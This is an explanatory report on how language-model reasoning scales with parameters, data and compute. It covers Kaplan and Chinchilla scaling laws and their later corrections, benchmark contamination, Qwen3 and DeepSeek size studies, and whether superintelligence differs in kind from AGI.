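# Does reasoning ability grow predictably with model size, and is superintelligence different in kind from AGI?

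## What do scale, reasoning, AGI and superintelligence mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and most general-purpose AI systems are built around one. For about a decade, developers improved these systems mostly by scaling them up, with bigger networks, more training text and more computation. The gains were regular enough for researchers to fit equations to them, called scaling laws. This regularity raises two questions. The first is how a model's reasoning ability changes as the model grows, trains for longer and uses more computation on each answer, and how far those trends extend. The second is whether, if the trends extend a long way, a superintelligent system would be a human-level AI with more of everything or a different kind of system. A difference in kind is one that more of the same ability, speed or resources would not remove. The first question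 is mostly empirical and the second is partly conceptual, and both depend on words that people use loosely.

### Size, data and compute

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, and training adjusts these numbers when the network makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The numbers are called parameters, and model size, written N, is the number of parameters. The model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The number of training tokens is written D.

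Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which set the pattern for later work, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) breaks it down. Running one token forward through the network to get a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter. Running backward to work out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

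Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the table of models in *ÜberWeb* (2026). Frontier models use more, though perhaps less than people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. That upper limit is roughly sixty times the figure for Qwen3-8B.

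A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the same table, Qwen3-1.7B took more than twice the compute of Llama-3.2-3B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, because Qwen3-1.7B trained on four times as much text. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and the compute formula counts only the 13 billion. So anyone who claims that reasoning improves "with scale" needs to specify whether they mean total parameters, active parameters, training text or compute.

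### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called a "base model".

Loss is the usual score for this stage. For each token in some text that the model has not seen, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all the tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone. Suppose the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another:

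Loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.125) / 2 ≈ 1.39  
Perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, then, this model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes perplexity this way, as an effective number of branches. If the model had assigned a probability of 1/2 both times, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

Laboratories used to keep these numbers private. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity (or, equivalently, loss) as a common measure of progress. According to the summary by overfeed.news (2026), *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If those are natural logarithms,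 perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in perplexity can accompany very large changes in what a model does. Comparing companies' scores is risky because the score also depends on the test text and how it is cut into tokens.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

A base model continues text, and a later stage of training makes it solve problems reliably. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by checking an answer or running a test.

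The 6ND rule needs adjusting for this stage because the model has to generate its own training data. For each generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate it, another through a reference copy of the model, and then the ordinary training computation. Using the per-parameter figures above, the total is about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

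None of this shows up in pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. By this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, and pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

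A reasoning model has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in words or symbols, that lead to a result. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the clues that didn't fit. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

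Writing out intermediate results helps a model because a single pass through the network goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only as many sequential steps on a hard question as on an easy one. The model can read back what it has written and continue from there, for as many steps as the problem needs. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat this as the main reason to look at written steps when judging whether a model reasons.

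Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10¹² operations on a 100-token answer and a hundred times that on a 10,000-token chain of thought. Developers can also have the model attempt a problem many times and pick one attempt. Neither method changes the model's size, so a graph of reasoning scores against parameters can mislead. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from later training and extra test-time compute, and less from size alone.

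### Tests of reasoning and tests of recall

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The test itself sets a floor and a ceiling on that score. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The last two scores are close to the ceiling, so we can't infer much from the small gain between them about whether models stopped improving.

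In these tests, reasoning means reaching a correct answer through several dependent steps. Nwadike and colleagues discuss two questions that show how this differs from recall. An MMLU item asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A reader who has never met the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out. An item from LogiQA, a test of logic, describes a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, and a conclusion that the programme would help all children. The flaw is that many of the children had already received some other education. To find it, a reader has to understand the claim and test each option against it, rather than recall a fact.

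A benchmark normally checks only the final answer, which a model can reach without reasoning. If the test questions were in its training text, it may reproduce the answers. Even without copying, a model trained on ten thousand school mathematics problems of a certain type can complete the next by familiarity, while one trained on only three may have to reason through it. Both get the same mark for a correct answer.

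Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions in public text and judged 13.8% of them contaminated. They estimated that contamination raised scores by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the category. They also tested whether six models could fill in hidden words or answer options, and 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. A few points cannot account for a rise from 44% to 90%, but they can change the ranking of models with similar scores. The effect may be larger on harder problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended.

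The same survey reports that larger models were more sensitive to contamination than smaller ones. If that holds generally, memorisation could explain part of any rise in scores with model size. The remedy is to test on unpublished questions, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Someone who says that AI progress is predictable may only mean that a smooth curve fits past data. This is a weak claim, because a curve with enough adjustable terms will fit almost any set of points, and fitting it to known results doesn't test whether it can predict new ones.

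A stronger claim is that the curve forecasts how a larger model of the same family will perform. To test this, researchers train a series of small models with one design and one mix of data, extend the curve, and record a prediction before they train the large model. Such predictions work well for pretraining loss. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established laws for loss with a much less conclusive literature on scores for particular tasks.

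The most demanding claim is that one can forecast which new abilities will appear, and at what scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was early to point out that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific capabilities. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included forecasts but acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable. When OpenAI published its loss curve in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

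Researchers have had partial success in predicting abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) shows that results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 could accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a rule for forecasting when an ability will appear during a training run, and in three blind trials the rule's intervals covered 24 of 25 cases. But in both studies the researchers had already chosen which ability to look for. Predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test is harder, and that kind of prediction matters most for superintelligence.

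### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. These are working definitions, and people dispute both.

Definitions of AGI differ largely over which humans the system must match. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that equals or exceeds top experts on essentially everything, a level no single person has ever reached. It also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ too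 much and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them.

More test results may not end the dispute. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

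The definition of superintelligence follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which AISafety.info quotes; others set the bar higher, at outperforming large organisations of experts. Bostrom's definition is based on performance and leaves open how the system works. *AI as IA* (2025) observes that accounts of this type usually treat "super" intelligence as just more of the same. If so, the definition alone cannot establish that superintelligence differs in kind from AGI. The size of the gap also depends on how AGI is defined. Surpassing the best experts is a large step from matching the median person, but a small one from "full" AGI. AI systems' abilities are also very uneven, so the first system to reach human level on its weakest tasks will probably be far above that level on many others.

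A score can rise smoothly while what a system can do changes abruptly. Suppose a problem has ten dependent steps, and a model has the same probability of getting each one right. At 80% per step, it solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% it solves about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how, when an ability needs several skills at once, the chances multiply, and steady improvement in each skill can look like the sudden arrival of the whole ability. People often care about the whole ability, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expresses doubt that anyone can predict such all-or-nothing results from the smoother measures. A smooth trend therefore doesn't rule out a system that can suddenly do what its predecessors could not. A sudden change wouldn't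 prove a difference in kind either, since the jump in the ten-step problem came entirely from more of the same skill.

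## How predictably does a larger model get better at predicting text?

Within one training recipe, text prediction improves very predictably with model size, so developers can forecast a large model's loss from small ones. But recipes change, and parameter count, the number people usually quote, is only one of the factors that determine loss.

### The first power laws

This kind of forecasting took its modern form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work and later co-founded Anthropic, studied transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured loss on pages held back from the same collection.

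Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each doubling of one of these multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. The factor was about 0.95 for parameters, 0.94 for text and 0.97 for compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was higher than loss on the web pages by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together.

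The same fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years matched this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the split between size and text

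That advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training text. The easiest method to picture trains models of different sizes with the same amount of compute, so bigger models get less text. Loss is higher when a model is too small to have enough capacity or too large to get enough text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley with the best size at the bottom.

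They repeated this for nine compute budgets and found that the best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute, as did the best amount of text. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. This became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

The team then tested the rule at Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The fits gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget, so the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test. It predicted text better on every part of a large and varied test collection, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. This was a single comparison and not a perfectly clean one, because Chinchilla also used a newer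 optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), which lowers loss by itself, and its larger training set was more likely to contain test text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the 2020 estimate to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each point in training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its models, however long they trained. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found other causes. It first reproduced the original set-up, in which the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.88 (the published figure of 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size). Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Correcting the warm-up, a period of gradually increasing adjustments at the start of training, then lowered it to 0.60, and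 tuning the optimiser lowered it to 0.52. That is close to Chinchilla's 0.50, and these runs did not use the decaying learning rate that Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential. A few technical choices in small runs had therefore changed the advice for models hundreds of times larger.

### The equation, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit one equation to all their runs:

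L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that an ideal predictor of this text would still have. A / N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, even if training goes perfectly, and B / D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

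The equation gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the loss when parameters, tokens, or both grow tenfold.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
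| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Adding parameters does not reduce the data penalty. Even an infinitely large model trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, which is higher than that of the 700-billion-parameter model in the last row.

The table also shows that returns can diminish predictably. A tenfold increase in parameters always divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in text always divides the data penalty by about 1.9. Raising both tenfold therefore roughly halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. Two more rounds would take it to 0.06 and then 0.03. Each round takes a hundred times as much computation as the one before and gains about half as much.

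Nobody has a settled explanation for the regularity. A common intuition is that a network learns frequent patterns first, and each of the rarer patterns left takes more capacity and text to learn and improves fewer predictions. That makes diminishing returns unsurprising, but it doesn't give the exponents. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, theory for very simple networks suggests a size exponent of 0.5, well above the 0.34 they measured. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* lists the lack of a solid theory among its caveats and notes that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature at their largest compute budgets, so their straight-line fits may overstate the best model size for very large budgets.

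### What the floor means

Text is partly unpredictable. After "she was born in", many places and years could follow, and the best a perfect predictor could do is give each its true probability. E is the average of this remaining uncertainty, called the entropy of the text. The floor of E = 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 7.

The 2020 power laws had no such term, so they implied that loss would eventually fall to zero, which is impossible for natural language. Kaplan's team knew this, and calculated that their trends for data and compute would contradict each other at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They guessed that this loss might be roughly the entropy of language, but warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. They also suggested that distance from the floor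 would be a more meaningful measure than loss itself. In the table, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 6% but removes half of the error that any model could remove.

The floor, E, depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, as loss does. According to 机器之心, OpenAI can report losses below 1 because it measures them on its own code, and code is more predictable than most prose. E limits how well anything could predict this text, but it is not a limit on reasoning, and how loss relates to reasoning is a separate question.

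Nobody has observed the floor directly, either. It is estimated by extending the fitted curve, so it changes when the fit changes, as Chinchilla's did. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures, then refitted the equation. They found two mistakes. The original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the original lead authors later confirmed. One sign of this was a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

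The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With them, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 instead of 1.94. Ten times the parameters gives 1.93, and ten times both the parameters and the training data gives 1.89. The original and corrected forecasts differ by a few hundredths near the data and by more further from it. For the largest model in the table, the original equation gives 1.81, slightly below the corrected floor of E = 1.82.

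The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data still held after the correction. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and the way the team had trained Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is more consistent with both. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts listed in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network designs. They refitted the equation with each version of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

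### Why size alone now predicts little

The 20-to-1 rule only covers how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this limit, because developers also pay every time someone uses a model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Many therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter. The original Chinchilla equation predicts a loss of 1.93 for it, about the same as for a model almost nine times its size. The corrected equation predicts 2.01, slightly worse than the larger model's 1.97. Both predictions stretch the equation well beyond the training runs behind it and assume the same kind of text, but they show that parameter count is not enough to judge a model's loss without the amount of training text.

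The loss also depends on the quality of the text, but the equation has no term for it. Its constants describe one dataset and one way of training. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code, the best split between model size and data moved slightly towards larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. A developer who filters the data well can get a lower loss from the same N and D, and an outsider who knows only those two numbers could not tell why.

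N is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Parts of these networks consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The original equation gives a size penalty of about 0.05 if N is Trinity Large's total of 400 billion parameters, but 0.15 if N is the 13 billion active for each token. The difference is nearly as large as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the table above. Neither figure is reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation to dense models, in which every parameter runs for every token.

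Better training methods also shift the whole curve. Researchers measure this improvement, called algorithmic efficiency, by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same result. If a method needs a third as much, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP does what used to take 3 × 10²⁶. The gain can vary with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in one a hundred thousand times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, with the benefit of adding experts shrinking as models grew, though Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the study's fixed amount of training text hid some of the gain. If Davidson's pattern is the common one, small experiments will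 underestimate some of the best methods, and a curve fitted to one training recipe will be a poor guide to the next.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much of recent progress came from methods rather than scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. The best public evidence comes from the two people who led the 2020 work. McCandlish said in a statement on 4 December that most of 2026's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. The compute figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

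Anthropic had expected otherwise. In early 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). "Most" allows for exceptions, and the largest Claude models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan reached a similar conclusion to McCandlish's on the same day. According to 机器之心's summary, he said that algorithms have improved so fast that a training run's total compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss is, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

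Outsiders usually can't look up the size of the strongest models, because leading laboratories seldom publish parameter counts and normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed from prices, chips and likely profit margins that the Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov used McCandlish's statement, a single sentence from the company, to lower that guess by almost a third, to about 450 billion.

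## What happens to reasoning scores when only model size changes?

Larger models in a family usually reason better, but each doubling in size tends to add less than the one before. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen3. The score rose from 28.21% at 0.6 billion parameters to 45.75% at 1.7 billion, but by only 1.79 points from 14 billion to 32 billion. Other evidence makes it unlikely that reasoning stops improving at a size well below the frontier, although these scores alone suggest that it does.

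Comparing models within one family is usually the closest outsiders can get to changing only size. Across families, differences in training can completely hide the effect of size. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and accuracy among nine open models. One with 14 billion parameters and extra training in reasoning scored 54%, while a general model with 34 billion scored 7%. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did find a trend in a larger sample. It tested 41 open models on stories in which a character believes something false, and accuracy was about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Families aren't perfectly controlled either. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that developers seldom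 publish the data and compute used for each size.

### Has Qwen3 reached a limit?

BeyondBench generates new problems for each test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The easy problems cover arithmetic and simple statistics, the medium problems cover number sequences, and the hard problems are puzzles such as Sudoku. The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows these results alongside scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) for the base models, before any later training. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

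| Parameters | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | MATH (base) | GPQA (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.2 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 26.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 70.6 | 42.3 | 24.4 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 28.3 |
| 4 billion | 82.2 | 59.5 | 34.3 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 36.9 |
| 8 billion | 82.4 | 60.2 | 36.8 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| 14 billion | 86.8 | 69.5 | 42.5 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 39.9 |
| 32 billion | 84.4 | 76.4 | 43.4 | 68.1 | 61.6 | 49.5 |

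The last step looks small partly because it averages a 6.9-point gain on medium problems with a 2.4-point loss on easy ones. On the easy problems, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its answer in the required format 93% of the time, against 99% for the 14-billion model, which may explain the loss. The step from 4 to 8 billion added even less, 1.2 points, but the next step added 6.5. Repeated runs of the larger models also differed by one or two points, so a single flat step is weak evidence of a limit.

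Qwen3's scores on the hard problems leveled off even though higher scores were possible. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than the largest Qwen3 model in the table, scored 52.1% on them, and OpenAI's o3 scored 61.8%. Other model families kept improving at sizes where Qwen3 leveled off. Google's Gemma rose from 21.7% to 36.7% on hard problems between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the older Qwen2.5 family rose from 26.3% to 33.4% between 32 and 72 billion.

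Shared training data would produce some flattening even if no limit is near. All the Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so a larger model reduced the size penalty in the Chinchilla equation but not the data penalty. As a rough estimate using the original constants, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.13, and going from 14 to 32 billion lowers it by about 0.04, so the later step should help less.

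Distillation narrows the gap further. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The Qwen team did this for its smaller models because it worked better than reinforcement learning and took a tenth of the computing time. A small model's score therefore depends partly on the size of its teacher. In the base models, which haven't gone through this stage, MATH scores still flatten after 8 billion parameters, so distillation can't be the whole explanation, but GPQA scores rise by another 5 points. Qwen's largest base model, a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, reached 71.8% on MATH, so higher scores were possible on that test too.

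Changing the training recipe can raise scores far more than doubling a model's size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, for models answering without a long chain of thought. Qwen3-4B scored 19.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 20.9%, but a later version of Qwen3-4B, the same size but trained differently, scored 47.4%. Qwen3's plateau probably reflects its training recipe and the choice of test questions more than a general limit on reasoning.

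### How much longer a problem can a larger model solve?

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are and how strong the model is. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by using problems of adjustable length. They gave more than 4,000 problems to each of five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string held an odd or even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. Each problem had between 2 and 500 items.

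For each model, accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer:

p = f + (s − f) × e^(−n / v)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and n is the number of items. Accuracy starts near s on very short problems and approaches a floor, f, on very long ones, where a model may still guess correctly. The key quantity is v, because accuracy decays more slowly when v is larger, which lets a model handle longer problems.

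On addition, v rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It grew as the parameter count raised to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters multiplied v by about 1.6. Returns diminished, since a model with ten times the parameters could handle lists only about five times as long. But v was still growing at 70 billion parameters, well past the size at which Qwen3's BeyondBench score flattened.

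The equation also shows how a steady gain can look like a plateau. Suppose s is 100%, f is 0, and a doubling in size raises v from 100 to 161. Accuracy rises from about 90% to 94% on lists of 10 numbers, from 37% to 54% on lists of 100, and from 0.7% to 4.5% on lists of 500. The same improvement in v adds 17 points on lists of 100 but only about 4 on the shorter and longer lists.

Larger models didn't reach correct answers in fewer tokens. Longer problems needed longer answers (on the lookup task, doubling the list made them 43% to 48% longer), but model size had little effect on length. Laber and colleagues suggest that carrying out a procedure takes a certain number of steps whichever model does it, and that training rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones. All five models also learned from the solutions of one teacher, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so they may have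 learned to write answers of similar length. The largest model needs roughly 47 times as much computation per token as the smallest, so it uses far more computation to produce an answer of the same length.

DeepSeek built four of the five models from Qwen models and the largest from a Llama model with a different tokenizer, so the largest model's scores are the most likely to differ for reasons other than size. The smaller models also lost marks on the bracket task because they often gave no answer, while the larger ones at least guessed. The tasks all have simple, known procedures, so they measure how long a model can follow a method without making a mistake, which is only part of what a mathematician or programmer does.

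### Knowledge, code and combining facts

Extra parameters seem to help more with knowledge than with reasoning. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used computer code as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine fixed compute budgets, much as the Chinchilla team had done. Compared with the model size that is usually best for overall loss, the best size was larger for knowledge questions and smaller, with more training text, for code.

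The training mix could have caused this, as 58% of it was factual text and only 20% was code. So Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment at the smallest budget with many different mixes. Adding more code raised the best model size for code, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when each made up the same share of its mix. The team thinks this is because facts are harder to compress. A programming rule applies to many programs, whereas knowing one country's capital doesn't help with the next.

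Combining facts is a separate skill from finding them. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) tested whether models could work out a password-like string from fictional documents, for example by joining a relative's name in one section to a birth year in another. Llama-3 8B succeeded 33% of the time alone and 80% as a team of three agents. Llama-2 13B, which is older and larger, succeeded 7% of the time alone and 20% as a team, even though it found 82% of the relevant facts. The newer training evidently helped more than 5 billion extra parameters did.

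Steele and Katz also argue that active parameters predict reasoning better than total parameters do, because Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but only 12 billion active ones, performed more like a 12-billion-parameter model. Their evidence is weak, because Mixtral's team of agents scored 53%, far above Llama-2 13B, which has about as many active parameters, and each score comes from only 15 trials.

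### When more parameters make reasoning worse

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the evidence that larger models reason better as circumstantial, and suggested that a clear demonstration of the opposite would be as valuable as a scaling law. Researchers have since found several cases of inverse scaling, in which performance worsens as models grow, and of U-shaped scaling, in which error falls with size and then rises. Most of these cases depend on how researchers trained the models.

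Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) came close to varying only model size in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256. When they held the number of experts active per token fixed, adding experts increased total parameters but not the computation per token. Pretraining loss fell steadily and scores on trivia and common sense rose, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra test-time compute removed the decline.

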